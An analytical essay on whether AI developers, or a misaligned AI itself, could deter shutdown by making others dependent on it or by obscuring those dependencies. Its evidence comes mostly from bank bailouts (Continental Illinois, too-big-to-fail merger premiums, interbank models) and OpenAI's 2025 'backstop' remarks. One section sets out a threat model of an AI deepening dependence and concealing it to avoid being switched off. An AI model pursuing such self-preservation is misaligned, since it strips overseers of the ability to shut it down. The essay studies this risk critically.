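# Engineered indispensability and strategic opacity: whether AI systems and their makers could deter shutdown by making its consequences feared

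## How fear of knock-on damage can stop a shutdown

Engineered indispensability means building or deepening other people's dependence on a system so that stopping it would do too much damage. Strategic opacity means keeping such dependencies hard to see, to gain from others' uncertainty about them. An AI company, or an AI system acting on its own behalf, might use either one to deter a shutdown. A shutdown here means an order or decision that stops an AI model, a service or a whole provider from operating. The closest precedent is the rescue of the Chicago bank Continental Illinois in May 1984.

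### The rescue of Continental Illinois

Continental was the seventh-largest bank in the United States. In the late 1970s its managers set out to make it one of the country's biggest corporate lenders, and by 1981 they had succeeded. Illinois law barred banks from opening branches, so Continental had few household savers and borrowed most of its money in large, short-term sums from other banks and investors, many of them abroad. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* (2023), insured deposits made up only about 15% of what it owed. Continental had been having trouble with its oil and gas loans for two years when rumours of bankruptcy set off a run in May 1984. It lost about 30% of its funding in ten days.

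On 17 May the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, although the insurance limit was $100,000. The same day, the Federal Reserve, the central bank, promised to lend Continental whatever cash it needed. In July, under a permanent rescue package, the FDIC bought problem loans, put in $1 billion of capital and took the right to 80% of the parent company. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* (1997) puts the eventual cost to the agency at about $1.1 billion.

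William Isaac, who chaired the FDIC at the time, told Congress that closing Continental Illinois would have tied up more than $30 billion of other people's money for years, with possibly catastrophic consequences for other banks and the economy (*Federal Assistance to Continental Illinois Corporation and Continental Illinois National Bank*, 1984). *Uncertainty as Commitment* (Nosal and Ordoñez, 2013) quotes his account of how his staff, working with "the sparse numbers we had at hand", reached a best estimate that a collapse might threaten or bring down more than 2,000 banks.

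Officials later disagreed about how many banks would have failed. The FDIC's staff put a detailed count on paper only in June, a month after the guarantee. The House Banking Committee's *Continental Illinois National Bank* (1985) records that they found 2,299 banks with money in Continental, 976 of them with more than $100,000 there. For 66 banks the sum exceeded their entire equity capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and for another 113 it was between half and all of it. C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, whose office supervised Continental, testified that the 66 would certainly have failed and many of the 113 with them, so that "we could easily have seen another hundred banking failures". Isaac denied that the FDIC had ever predicted a number, and put the first round of failures lower than Conover had. When the committee's chairman asked for the written analyses,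 Isaac replied that there were none, and that the business consisted of "educated guesses".

Conover's figure of 100 is therefore the closest thing to an official estimate, and it is about a twentieth of the 2,000 that regulators had feared. The 2,000 appears to be the number of banks that had any money in Continental.

Even a hundred seems high if one counts direct losses alone. The House staff objected that the FDIC's percentages left out deposit insurance and whatever creditors would have recovered from Continental's assets. A bank with 80% of its capital in Continental would still have a fifth of its capital left even if it recovered nothing. Isaac replied that the small banks together would probably have lost more than $1 billion, and that some would have failed. But they had almost $6 billion at stake, so a $1 billion loss would have been about a sixth of it. At that rate, a bank would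 have lost all its capital only if it had about six times that amount in Continental. Isaac's better argument was that a liquidation would have frozen the money for years, and a bank that is solvent on paper can still run out of cash.

Regulators also worried about larger banks. A week after the guarantee, rumours of funding trouble at Manufacturers Hanover in New York sent its shares down 11% in a day and lowered those of other big banks. But according to Federal Reserve History, studies of bank share prices from the period give mixed and generally weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread. In the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Claims U.S. Won't Let Big Banks Fail* (1985), Fernand St Germain, the committee's chairman, maintained that the banking system and Continental's correspondents, the smaller banks that used its services, would have survived without the rescue. Nobody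 can test this claim, because the rescue went ahead.

### The decision, and two ways to tilt it

The regulators faced a comparison that arises whenever an authority considers stopping something on which others depend. (An authority here is whoever can order the shutdown or the rescue: a regulator, a court, a ministry or a central bank.) Let H be the expected harm of letting the institution run on. Let C be the collateral cost, the damage that stopping it would do to the people and firms that depended on it. The authority stops the institution only if

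H > C.

In Continental's case, H was the cost of the rescue plus the encouragement it gave other banks to take risks at the FDIC's expense, and C was the damage that closing the bank would have caused. For a dangerous AI model, H would be the harm the model might do if it stayed on, and C the harm that shutting it down would do to the hospitals, firms and public offices that had come to rely on it. The rule is sound, because an authority that ignored C would do a great deal of needless damage. But it becomes a problem when the party facing shutdown can influence C or what the authority believes about C.

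One way to discourage a shutdown is to increase the harm it would actually do. The links and dependencies that do this are called *entanglement*. Continental, for example, cleared cheques for hundreds of smaller banks, ran payrolls for companies and handled clearing accounts for major commodities exchanges. The FDIC's staff cited all of these services as grounds for finding the bank "essential", which legally exempted it from the usual rule that the agency could spend no more on helping a bank than a liquidation would cost. Entanglement therefore made Continental's rescue both more likely and larger.

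The bank's entanglement with other banks was not necessarily planned. The House staff traced the bank's troubles to its managers' wish to become one of the top three commercial lenders, and saw other banks' deposits as a way to fund that growth. Such entanglement becomes engineered indispensability only if someone creates or deepens it to make a shutdown too damaging. Whether other banks did this would have to be established separately.

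The other way is to make the damage uncertain. Opacity protects an institution if officials give the worst case more weight than the average, or if hidden links mean that losses could be far above the likely figure but not far below it. Officials often have a personal reason to focus on the worst case, because they are clearly responsible for a collapse that follows their order, while the harm from leaving things alone tends to come later and could be blamed on several parties. Uncertainty alone need not change the decision, because errors that are equal in both directions leave the average estimate the same.

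Something similar happened at Continental two years before the run. In July 1982 Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank, failed. Continental had bought $1 billion of its loans, many of them bad. Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chairman, and Conover then urged Continental's directors to change the bank's management and lending policy. The directors refused. In Isaac's recollection, which the FDIC takes from the journalist William Greider, they told the regulators that "this will be the end of the bank and you will be to blame". The regulators did not follow up with a formal order. Isaac thought it would have taken "real gumption" to do so with one of the biggest banks in the world, when no one knew what would happen. The story is second-hand, but it shows how little the directors needed to do to resist a demand much milder than closure. They pointed to a danger that the regulators could neither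 measure nor rule out, without having hidden anything or built anything for the purpose.

Uncertainty about knock-on damage can also make a rescue less likely. In Nosal and Ordoñez's model, a government that cannot tell an isolated failure from a general crisis may wait to learn more and let the first bank fail, so it is unclear whether hiding one's dependencies is a good strategy for avoiding shutdown.

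### Contagion, guarantees and threats that lapse

Three ideas from banking explain why the comparison so often comes out in favour of the institution.

*Contagion* is the spread of one institution's failure to others, through their links or through loss of confidence. Continental's correspondent banks were exposed through the deposits they held there, while Manufacturers Hanover suffered from lost confidence when its shares fell on a rumour. The economist George Kaufman has explained why people think banks are especially prone to contagion. Banks have little capital or cash, owe much of their money on demand, and lend heavily to one another. When a steel mill fails, by contrast, its competitors may pick up its customers. In *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation* (1996), Kaufman nevertheless considered the fear exaggerated. In his reading of the record, nationwide contagion had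 been uncommon, and depositors could generally tell a sound bank from an unsound one when their own money was at risk. He also observed that the fear persisted despite the evidence and continued to shape policy. Because authorities act on what they believe, an exaggerated fear of contagion can protect a bank as well as an accurate one can.

An *implicit guarantee* is a widely held belief, not written in law, that the state will rescue an institution. According to the House Banking Committee, earlier rescues in the United States and Britain had persuaded investors by 1984 that the largest banks were "failsafe". Depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to ask about risk, and they will accept a lower interest rate from a large bank than from a small one. Conover strengthened the belief when he conceded to Congress that regulators could not have closed any of the eleven largest banks and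 paid off only the insured depositors. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that there was now a new kind of bank, "too big to fail", and the phrase came into common use.

The FDIC considers the phrase "too big to fail" inaccurate and prefers "too big to liquidate". Continental's shareholders lost their investment and its top managers lost their jobs, but the state protected the bank's creditors and kept the bank running. An AI company's owners could likewise be ruined and its executives dismissed, even if the state dared not interrupt its service. An AI system that wanted only to keep running would have less reason to mind those losses.

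A threat is *time-inconsistent* when it is best to announce it beforehand but not to carry it out when the moment comes. The FDIC faced this problem in the spring of 1984. It wanted large depositors to watch their banks more carefully, so in 1983 it had begun to experiment with a "modified payoff", under which depositors above the insurance limit would get back only part of their money when a bank failed. It used the method in 13 cases, most of them in March and April 1984, and hoped to extend it to banks of every size. Imposing losses during the run on Continental would have made the threat credible for the future, but it would also have risked the collapse that regulators feared. In May the FDIC guaranteed everyone, which effectively ended the experiment.

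Banks can foresee this. If a bank's managers expect the authority to give way, the announced policy will not restrain them, and they may take on more risk. The same applies to a law that lets a ministry switch off an AI provider. If the provider expects the ministry to back down, even a clearly written law will have little effect on the provider's conduct.

### Failure, shutdown and the thing that stops

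Continental's crisis was a *failure*, meaning that the firm was running out of money, whereas a shutdown is an order to stop. Both can cause the same interruption for customers, but in a shutdown the authority itself causes it.

A bank in a run closes unless an authority finds the money to save it, defends the decision and takes the blame for the expense, so hesitation worked against Continental. Hesitation would help an AI service that has become dangerous, because the service keeps running unless somebody shuts it down. An authority that is frightened of the consequences, or merely undecided, leaves it on.

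The remedies also differ. Money can fix a financial failure, and Continental stopped being much of a danger once it had new capital, fewer bad loans and new managers. A bankrupt AI company might sell its models and contracts to a rival, and its customers might notice little change. But a model that helps its users attack power grids is just as dangerous after a bailout, and an authority that keeps it running for the sake of its customers also keeps the hazard. Evidence about bank rescues therefore applies most directly to the failure of AI companies, and only by analogy to shutdown orders.

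It also matters what the order covers. An authority might stop:

- one model, while the company's other models go on working;
- one service, such as a chat application or the interface through which other firms' software calls the models;
- one provider, with everything it runs;
- a class of systems across all providers, for example every AI agent that can spend money without a person's approval.

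The collateral damage usually increases down the list, mainly because fewer substitutes remain. Users of a withdrawn model can often switch to its predecessor or a competitor's product, though they lose some time and quality. If the order covers a whole class, they have nothing similar to switch to. A claim that "AI" has become impossible to switch off may be true of the class but false of any single model, and an institution that wanted to deter its own shutdown would have a reason to blur the two.

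### Who might do the deterring

*Can't we just unplug it?* grew out of a conversation at the British Foreign Office about shutting down a dangerous AI. The essay lists six properties that make this harder, including dependence, which it treats much like a bank being too big to fail. Dependence makes unplugging the system less desirable and gives everyone who benefits from it a reason to resist. This complicates the simple rule above, which assumes a single authority weighing a single harm, because in practice the people involved may not agree to a shutdown.

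The same essay distinguishes a system's incentives from those of its developers. A company has an ordinary commercial motive to make customers dependent, because dependent customers stay, and any protection from shutdown may be a by-product. It also has officers whom a court can question. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might deepen dependence because being switched off would prevent it from reaching those goals. It might do so without its developers' knowledge. The essay finds that the AI system has a clearer incentive for concealment than the company does. However, it is chiefly concerned with systems that hide their power or harmful aims, which differs from hiding how many hospitals rely on them.

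Whether either strategist could deter a shutdown in practice turns on four questions.

1. Is the dependence deliberate? Continental became entangled while chasing growth, and an AI company could do the same with no thought of protection.
2. Does opacity help the party that hides? Officials may hold back from what they cannot see, or they may wait, investigate and then act.
3. Is the feared damage real? In 1984 the fear and the later estimate differed by a factor of about twenty.
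4. Can planning remove the deterrent? The regulators of 1984 had no workable procedure for closing a bank of Continental's size. By Isaac's own testimony, paying back the insured depositors alone would have taken a month or more.

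## The banking precedent: evidence that banks made themselves hard to close

Continental Illinois became entangled while chasing growth, and its managers may never have considered that this could help the bank in a crisis. In *Political Economy of Controlling Systemic Risk*, the economist Edward Kane (2010) was harsher about the large financial firms that governments rescued in 2008. Officials call such firms "systemically important", meaning that their collapse could bring down others, but Kane described them as firms that "have made themselves difficult to fail and unwind".

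### Kane's account

Kane starts with the *safety net*, meaning the deposit insurance, emergency loans and guarantees that a state uses to protect banks and their creditors. A bank that borrows heavily to take risks keeps the profits if the risks pay off, but taxpayers bear part of the losses if they don't. Kane treats this as a subsidy with a market value. He thinks powerful firms shape their lobbying, product lines, accounting and legal structure to collect more of it.

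Kane traces the subsidy to political clout, managers' opportunism, and a flexible structure that lets a firm reorganize around whatever rule is in force. He gives less weight to size and complexity in themselves. If he is right, a cap on size will achieve less than hoped, because a firm with clout and a flexible structure will find a way around it.

Clout works through officials' careers. A senior regulator serves a limited term on a fairly low salary and may hope to work in the industry afterwards. Resisting the industry's lobbying brings certain and immediate criticism, while any censure for giving way usually comes years later, after investigators have pieced the story together and the official has left. Kane compares the arrangement to a long-running poker game in which the taxpayer always loses and nobody else wants to change the rules. The rule that an authority stops an institution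 only if H > C assumed that the authority weighs only harm to the public. In Kane's account, officials also weigh harm to themselves, so a firm with clout can influence the decision without changing H or C.

Kane's paper makes an argument but does not test it statistically. The events of 2008 fit part of that argument. In March the US authorities supported Bear Stearns, an investment bank with $395 billion in assets. In September they let the larger Lehman Brothers, with $691 billion, go bankrupt, and days later they protected the creditors of the insurer AIG. Size alone did not decide who got help. But these events do not show that clout decided it either, because officials dealing with AIG had just seen what Lehman's bankruptcy did to the markets.

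### What banks paid to cross $100 billion

A bank's clout is hard to measure, but banks should be willing to pay for a place inside the government safety net. In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, Brewer and Jagtiani (2011) looked for such payments in 406 mergers between publicly traded American banking companies from 1991 to 2004. Congress had passed a law in 1991 to make rescues of large banks harder. The law allowed an exception when a failure would seriously damage the economy, if two thirds of the FDIC's board, two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, the Treasury Secretary and the President agreed.

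A company that buys another usually offers more than the market price. Brewer and Jagtiani took the offer price per share, subtracted the target's share price five trading days before the announcement, and multiplied the difference by the number of shares. They then sorted the deals by whether each bank had $100 billion in assets, the size at which they thought investors began to expect a rescue:

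- in eight deals, neither bank had reached $100 billion but the merged bank did;
- in some, the buyer was already above the line and the target was not;
- in a few, both banks were already above it;
- in most, the merged bank was still below it, and these deals served as the baseline.

If banks valued the expectation of rescue, buyers should have paid an extra premium in the eight deals that took them over the threshold. Buyers already above it would have had no such reason to pay more.

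The dollar figures fitted this prediction. After adjusting for the banks' riskiness, growth, market valuation and other features, Brewer and Jagtiani found that crossing the line added about $2.8 billion to the premium, or about $0.9 billion when the two banks merged as equals. Buyers already above the line paid nothing extra for smaller targets. Brewer and Jagtiani put the total extra over the eight deals at $15.3 billion or more, because that figure counts only what went to the targets' shareholders, and the buyers' own shareholders and creditors may also have benefited.

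The estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for size. The eight targets had average assets of $63 billion, compared with $3 billion in the baseline, and larger companies sell for larger dollar premiums. Based on the study's averages, the premium was about 3.9% of the target's assets in the eight deals and 4.0% in the baseline. The dollar calculation also produced an extra premium of about $3.3 billion for mergers in which both banks were already above the threshold and had no new status to gain.

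Brewer and Jagtiani therefore repeated the test with the premium as a percentage of the target's share price. The puzzling premium for two very large banks disappeared, so it had probably reflected size. The premium for crossing the threshold remained, but only at the 10% significance level, meaning that if crossing made no difference, chance alone would produce so strong a result up to one time in ten. The unadjusted premium averaged 36% in the eight deals and 29% in the baseline, but the eight varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. They had also tried several other thresholds, including $150 billion and $200 billion, before settling on $100 billion, and a threshold chosen this way deserves less confidence than one fixed beforehand.

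The stock and bond markets provide separate evidence. Around the announcement, the combined share value of the two merging banks rose more than market movements would predict, and it rose most in deals that crossed the line. Investors seem to have thought these mergers created value, rather than only moving money from the buyer to the target's shareholders. After crossing the line, buyers could also issue bonds at a smaller margin over US Treasury rates, while buyers already above it got no such saving. The bond result is closer to what a guarantee would produce, because bondholders care mainly about being repaid. However, a merged bank may also be safer because its loans are more diversified.

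The clearest sign that investors valued a guarantee comes from the day in 1984, after Continental's rescue, when Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, made his admission about the eleven largest banks. Brewer and Jagtiani cite a 1990 study of that day by O'Hara and Shaw. Investors relied on a list of banks in the *Wall Street Journal*, which differed from the Comptroller's. Shares in the banks on the newspaper's list rose by an average of 1.3% more than expected. Shares in other banks slipped, and those just below the cut-off lost most. Nothing about the banks had changed that day, so the share prices must have responded to beliefs about rescue. This gave banks just below the cut-off a reason to grow.

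Later work casts doubt on whether shareholders gained from acting on that reason. In *Are the Largest Banks Valued More Highly?*, Minton, Stulz and Taboada (2019) found that, among the largest banks, larger ones had lower valuations in normal times, though much less so during the crisis. They also found that shareholders lost when large banks crossed a too-big-to-fail threshold through acquisitions. This may not flatly contradict Brewer and Jagtiani, because the buyers' shares mostly fell in their sample too, even though the buyer and target together gained value. But it weakens the claim that becoming too big to fail was worth the price to the shareholders who paid it. If those shareholders lost, the managers either misjudged the value of the guarantee or wanted something else from the merger.

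### European banks that later needed rescue

The American study could not test whether buyers received the protection they had supposedly paid for, but the 2008 crisis made such a test possible in Europe. Molyneux, Schaeck and Zhou (2014), in *‘Too Systemically Important to Fail’ in Banking*, studied 162 deals by 54 banks in nine EU countries between 1997 and 2007, then looked at which banks governments rescued in 2008 and 2009.

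They first predicted each premium from ordinary motives for a merger, such as market power, efficiency and the target's growth. They then split the remainder into random error, which could be positive or negative, and an excess that could never be negative. They interpreted the excess as payment for better access to the safety net. This method follows Kane more closely than a size threshold does, because the excess could include payment for clout or a flexible structure as well as for size.

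Banks that had paid more of this excess before the crisis were more likely to need and receive a rescue. This held for domestic and cross-border deals, and for capital injections and guarantees. It also held for a bank's average excess per deal, not just its total, so the finding does not simply reflect how many deals a bank made.

The link between acquisitions and rescues may still reflect the kind of bank that makes acquisitions. The comparison group contained 4,318 banks that governments had not rescued, while only 54 banks in the whole study had made a deal. The equation that predicted rescues included national supervision and deposit insurance, but not bank size. Big banks buy other banks, and governments rescue big banks, so acquisitions and rescues could go together even if no bank had paid for protection.

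Overpaying can also weaken a bank, making it more likely to need help. To tell whether overpaying protected banks, one would have to look only at those in distress and check whether governments more often saved the ones that had overpaid. The authors warn that omitted variables and measurement errors may have distorted their results in unknown ways.

Molyneux and colleagues also tested for entanglement more directly. If the buyers had become more dependent on other banks, or other banks on them, the banks' share prices should have begun to move together more closely. In the 86 deals with usable data, the researchers found almost no relation between the excess premium and later changes in these correlations. Share prices are an imperfect guide to links between banks, but the study gives no sign that buyers were paying the excess premium for entanglement.

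### Other reasons to pay a high price

*Economies of scale* are the most obvious alternative explanation. A larger bank can spread the cost of computers, branches and staff over more customers. Brewer and Jagtiani allowed for this by including the target's size relative to the buyer's. But that ratio would miss any commercial advantage that begins at about $100 billion, which they note is also the size that separates national banks from regional ones. Buyers might well pay more for national reach, and that would produce the same jump in price as an expected rescue.

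*Market power* is another possible explanation for the premiums. Two banks with branches in the same towns can merge, close some of the branches and charge customers more. Brewer and Jagtiani allowed for this only roughly, by recording whether the banks had headquarters in the same state. Molyneux and colleagues used a better measure, which compares a bank's prices with its costs. They found that buyers paid more for targets with market power and for those in concentrated markets, so market power explains part of the European premiums. They removed that part before estimating the excess.

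A buyer may also want to diversify, so that a bad year in one region or line of business does less harm. Brewer and Jagtiani adapted their method from a study of American bank mergers in the 1980s by Benston, Hunter and Wall, who concluded that diversification explained most of the deals and found little evidence that banks wanted to exploit the safety net. Brewer and Jagtiani included measures of how closely the merging banks' earnings moved together, so this alternative explanation is less of a problem for their result.

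*Managers' ambition* is the hardest explanation to exclude. An executive may overpay out of overconfidence, or because running a larger bank brings more money and prestige. Molyneux and colleagues tested whether chief executives' bonuses and ages explained the premiums and found no effect, but they had the data for only 54 deals. Their method also counts any one-sided overpayment that the other variables do not explain as a payment for the safety net, so a bank that paid too much in a bidding war would look much like one buying protection.

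### Lending in a circle

Before 2008, banks owed one another large sums, and some of these debts formed circles that could have been cancelled out. Eisert and Eufinger (2012), in *Interbank network and bank bailouts*, explain how a chance of rescue can make such seemingly pointless debts profitable.

Suppose Bank A borrows 100 from an uninsured creditor and puts the money into a project that either pays well or returns nothing. For simplicity, assume there is no interest and every failed bank has a 50% chance of rescue, whatever happens to the others. If the project fails, the creditor receives 100 when the government rescues A and nothing otherwise, so the expected repayment in that case is 50.

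Now let the same 100 go round a circle first. A lends it to B, B lends it to C, and C lends it back to A, which then invests in the project as before. A now owes 100 to its original creditor and 100 to C, while B owes A 100. If the project fails, there are four possibilities:

1. With probability 1/2, the government rescues A, and the creditor receives 100.
2. With probability 1/4, the government lets A fail but rescues C, which A's default has made insolvent. C repays B, and B repays A. A now has 100 to divide between two equal claims, so the creditor receives 50.
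3. With probability 1/8, A and C both fail and the government rescues B. B repays A, and the creditor again receives 50.
4. With probability 1/8, the government rescues nobody, and the creditor receives nothing.

The expected repayment has risen from 50 to 68.75, although the circle financed nothing new. The creditor now has three chances of receiving public money, so it should accept a lower interest rate from A.

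In the paper's main model, two banks in different countries place deposits of size K with each other. Each also owes an amount c to ordinary creditors. If both banks fail and only one is rescued, the other's creditors recover a fraction K/(c + K) of their claims. With c = 1, that is half when K = 1 and nine tenths when K = 9. The banks therefore increase K until each one's debts reach the most a government can afford to cover. The model assumes that the chance of rescue drops to zero beyond that limit.

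Banks also prefer to invest in the same industry, so that they succeed or fail together. If they invest in different industries, a successful bank may have to pay its earnings to the creditors of its failed partner, or may fail too. Its shareholders then receive dividends less often and demand larger ones, which leaves less to promise the creditors.

Eisert and Eufinger mention Germany's Landesbanks, which are publicly owned regional banks, as real evidence of circular lending. According to a 2006 report by the rating agency Fitch, these banks bought large amounts of one another's bonds after losing their explicit state guarantee. Eisert and Eufinger call this evidence anecdotal. The timing fits their theory, but the banks may simply have needed buyers for bonds that had become harder to sell.

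The model bears only indirectly on engineered indispensability, because it holds the chance of rescue fixed. The circle lets creditors collect more from rescues that would happen anyway, but it does not make a government less willing to let a bank fail. The authors point out that if closer links also made a rescue more likely, banks would have even more reason to form them, but they leave this effect out of the model.

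### How the riskiest banks become the hubs

Altinoglu and Stiglitz (2022), in *Collective Moral Hazard and the Interbank Market*, do include the government's decision. They ask why a few large banks sit at the centre of the financial system, with many smaller banks connected to them, and why those large banks tend to be risky.

In their model, every bank can choose a safe project or a risky one. Both have the same average return, so the risky project adds danger without benefit to society. The risky projects all do badly in the same year, but some banks' projects have returns that vary more than others'. If enough banks lose money at once, they have to sell productive assets to owners who use them less well. The government can prevent this by giving the failing banks money. It cannot credibly promise beforehand to withhold the money, because of the same time inconsistency that undid the FDIC's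 policy in 1984.

A rescue can make the riskiest project the most attractive, as an example with invented numbers shows. The safe project returns 100. Bank X's risky project returns 150 in a good year and 50 in a bad one, while Bank Y's returns 120 or 80. Good and bad years are equally likely, so all three projects average 100. If a rescue raises any return below 90 to 90, X's project averages 120 and Y's 105, while the safe project still averages 100.

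Other banks cannot invest in X's project themselves, but they can lend to X, and they give up their own projects to do so. X becomes so large and so connected to the other banks that the government cannot let it fail. In a bad year X passes some of the rescue money on to its lenders, which insures them even though the government never rescues them directly. This insurance makes them willing to be exposed to X's risks. Since they all share those risks, losses in a bad year are large enough to force a rescue.

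This is only one of two possible outcomes. If every bank chooses the safe project, there is no crisis and no rescue. A bank that took risks alone would bear its own losses, so it would have no reason to do so. The risky outcome occurs only if many banks expect one another to take risks.

The mechanism also needs a market in which banks can lend to one another. Without one, the government could concentrate its help on a few banks. The rest would expect nothing and invest safely, so there would never be enough losses to cause a crisis. With one, help given to a few banks reaches all of them. The paper calls it ironic that rescuing only the most important banks, a policy governments adopt to discourage risk-taking, helps create such banks.

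Altinoglu and Stiglitz deliberately leave out economies of scale, regulation and technology, which also help to make some banks large. Their model therefore shows that implicit guarantees could produce hubs, but not that they produced the existing ones. In the model, bank X becomes indispensable because other banks accept an attractive investment it offers, not because it sets out to frighten the government. An observer who found a risky bank at the centre of the system, with a guarantee and many dependants, therefore could not tell from this whether anyone had planned it.

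### A contract that changes the rescue

In an example by Egressy and Wattenhofer (2021), in *Bailouts in Financial Networks*, by contrast, two banks create a new link specifically to influence the authority. There are three banks and a central bank:

- U has 2 in cash and owes V 4.
- V has no cash and owes the central bank 2.
- W has 2 in cash and owes the central bank 2.

A bank that defaults loses half its assets, and the central bank has first claim on the rest. Bank U is 2 short. If it defaults, it loses 1 and pays bank V the remaining 1, so V cannot pay its own debt in full. Bank W is sound.

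The central bank follows a known rule. It chooses the rescue that minimizes the value destroyed by defaults plus λ times its own losses (unpaid claims plus the cost of any rescue). The result is the same for any λ above 1. The tables here use λ = 2, so the central bank counts each unit of its own losses twice.

**Before the new contract**

| Bank rescued | Value destroyed | Central bank's own loss | Total at λ = 2 | V ends with | W ends with | Central bank ends with |
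|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| U | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| V | 1 | 1 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The central bank rescues V, at a cost of only 1. V survives but is left with nothing. V would have preferred the central bank to rescue U, because U would then have paid its debt of 4 in full and V would have kept 2.

V therefore makes its own rescue more expensive. It borrows 1 from W and promises to pay back 2. V now has 1 in cash but owes 4 in total. W could cover its debt of 2 before the contract, but now it has only 1 in cash and depends on repayment from V.

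**After the new contract**

| Bank rescued | Value destroyed | Central bank's own loss | Total at λ = 2 | V ends with | W ends with | Central bank ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| U | 0 | 2 | **4** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| V | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Rescuing V directly would now cost 2, the same as rescuing U. But rescuing U also prevents the loss from U's default, so the central bank chooses U. V receives its 4, pays its debts and keeps 1. W collects 2 from V, pays the central bank and also keeps 1. V and W have each gained 1, and the central bank has fallen from 3 to 2.

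The banks gain 2 between them while the central bank loses only 1, because the new rescue saves the 1 that U's default would have destroyed. An economist who counted everyone's money equally might prefer the second outcome, but the central bank does not, because it gives extra weight to public money. The contract also raises the cost of doing nothing from 4.5 to 7.5, which is how engineered indispensability would work. But the central bank would have stepped in anyway, so the contract changes only which bank it rescues and how much it pays.

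The trick depends on demanding conditions. V and W have to see the crisis coming, know who owes what to whom, and know the central bank's rule. The central bank has to keep to the rule. It also has to honour a contract signed on the eve of the crisis, because V and W would gain nothing if it could disregard such contracts. Egressy and Wattenhofer conclude that banks can exploit a rescue rule that is fixed and public.

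In another of their examples, a large bank has a shortfall of 100, and five small banks caught up in its failure have shortfalls of 1 each. The central bank can save all five for 5 and let the large one fail. Having many dependants therefore does not always protect an institution, because the authority may be able to help them directly.

### How much of this was deliberate?

Banks had a motive to make themselves hard to close. The share prices of 1984 and the later savings on bonds indicate that investors and lenders valued an expected rescue, and bank managers could see this too. Some evidence, chiefly the prices banks paid in mergers, suggests that they acted on this motive, though those prices have other possible explanations.

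There is much less evidence of intent. Brewer and Jagtiani, like Molyneux and colleagues, infer what buyers wanted from what they paid. They have no internal documents or testimony in which a manager gives protection as the reason for a deal. The models show what a calculating bank might do, but they cannot show that any particular bank reasoned this way. Kane makes the strongest claim about purpose, with the least direct evidence.

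Even a bank that deliberately sought an implicit guarantee may have wanted cheaper borrowing and not been thinking about closure. Such a guarantee lowers a bank's borrowing costs even in the many years when nobody considers closing it. That is enough to explain why a bank would want to become too big to fail, and protection from closure may have been an added benefit. An AI company would need a comparable everyday reward for making others depend on it, or a real fear that an authority might order it to stop, to follow the same path.

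## The case that AI companies would do the same

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, published in late 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that OpenAI could profit from seeming too big to fail even if no government ever rescued it. He doubted that OpenAI was mainly after a bailout, since a bailed-out company might never regain the trust of investors and the public. The rewards he described come before any bailout, while the company is still growing. They resemble the cheap borrowing that banks enjoyed when nobody was thinking of closing them.

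### What a developer gains without a bailout

One reward is government support for what AI developers want, including permits for data centres, more electricity and some protection from lawsuits over their training data. Leicht saw this support becoming harder to defend as the public turned against AI. A company that looks too big to fail can warn wavering politicians that ending the support might crash the stock market, ruin the firms it has signed deals with and leave the state to cover the losses.

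Seeming indispensable also helps a developer raise money. Data centres are risky investments, and investors worried about an AI bubble would be reassured if they thought the US government would step in. For banks, researchers could look for this effect in bond prices and in share prices from 1984. Leicht has no such figures for OpenAI, so this part of his argument rests on what investors would plausibly want.

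He gives three reasons for the impression. AI companies had driven a long rise in share prices, and no president wants to be in office when the market crashes. OpenAI had also signed deals with chip makers, cloud companies, older American corporations and foreign governments, which would lose something if it failed and might lobby for it. And AI was becoming a utility, a basic input to the economy and a strategic resource that the United States would not want to lose to China.

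AI's value as a utility gives officials a reason to protect the industry, but it protects OpenAI only if they cannot separate the company from the industry. Leicht thinks they would struggle to, because OpenAI has become almost synonymous with AI and its collapse would damage the deals and optimism its rivals also depend on. He compares OpenAI to the British East India Company, which received subsidies and protective laws when it got into financial trouble in the 1770s, because Britain relied on it for trade and administration.

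Leicht thinks the impression is partly a natural result of growth and partly a "crafted posture". He accepts developers asking for help for the whole industry but objects when one of them seeks an advantage over its competitors. He also doubts that the posture would bring a rescue.

### The "backstop" episode

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, explained at a *Wall Street Journal* event how the company hoped to pay for its chips. She mentioned banks, private equity firms and perhaps government, which could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let the financing happen. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly." Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted the exchange in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

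Friar retracted the remark the same evening. According to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out any federal bailout. The news report *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI* quotes his reasoning that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models, and "if one fails, others will take its place". In terms of the rule H > C, Sacks was arguing that C is small for any single provider.

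Altman also replied that day, in a post quoted in CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that "if we screw up and can’t fix it, we should fail". He made an exception for loan guarantees to American chip factories, which OpenAI had discussed with the government. He also thought governments might build and own computing capacity for their own purposes.

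OpenAI had nevertheless asked for public money. Nine days before the interview, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), had written to the White House urging it to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. The 35% credit would have paid for a large part of OpenAI's building programme. Lehane also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees, but these were for manufacturers of products such as transformers, copper and electrical steel. Altman's denial, read narrowly, is consistent with that letter, because a tax credit makes a data centre cheaper to build, whereas a guarantee pays the lenders if the borrower cannot. Warren objected that Altman had declined a guarantee for OpenAI without rejecting support for the industry as a whole, from which OpenAI would gain a great deal.

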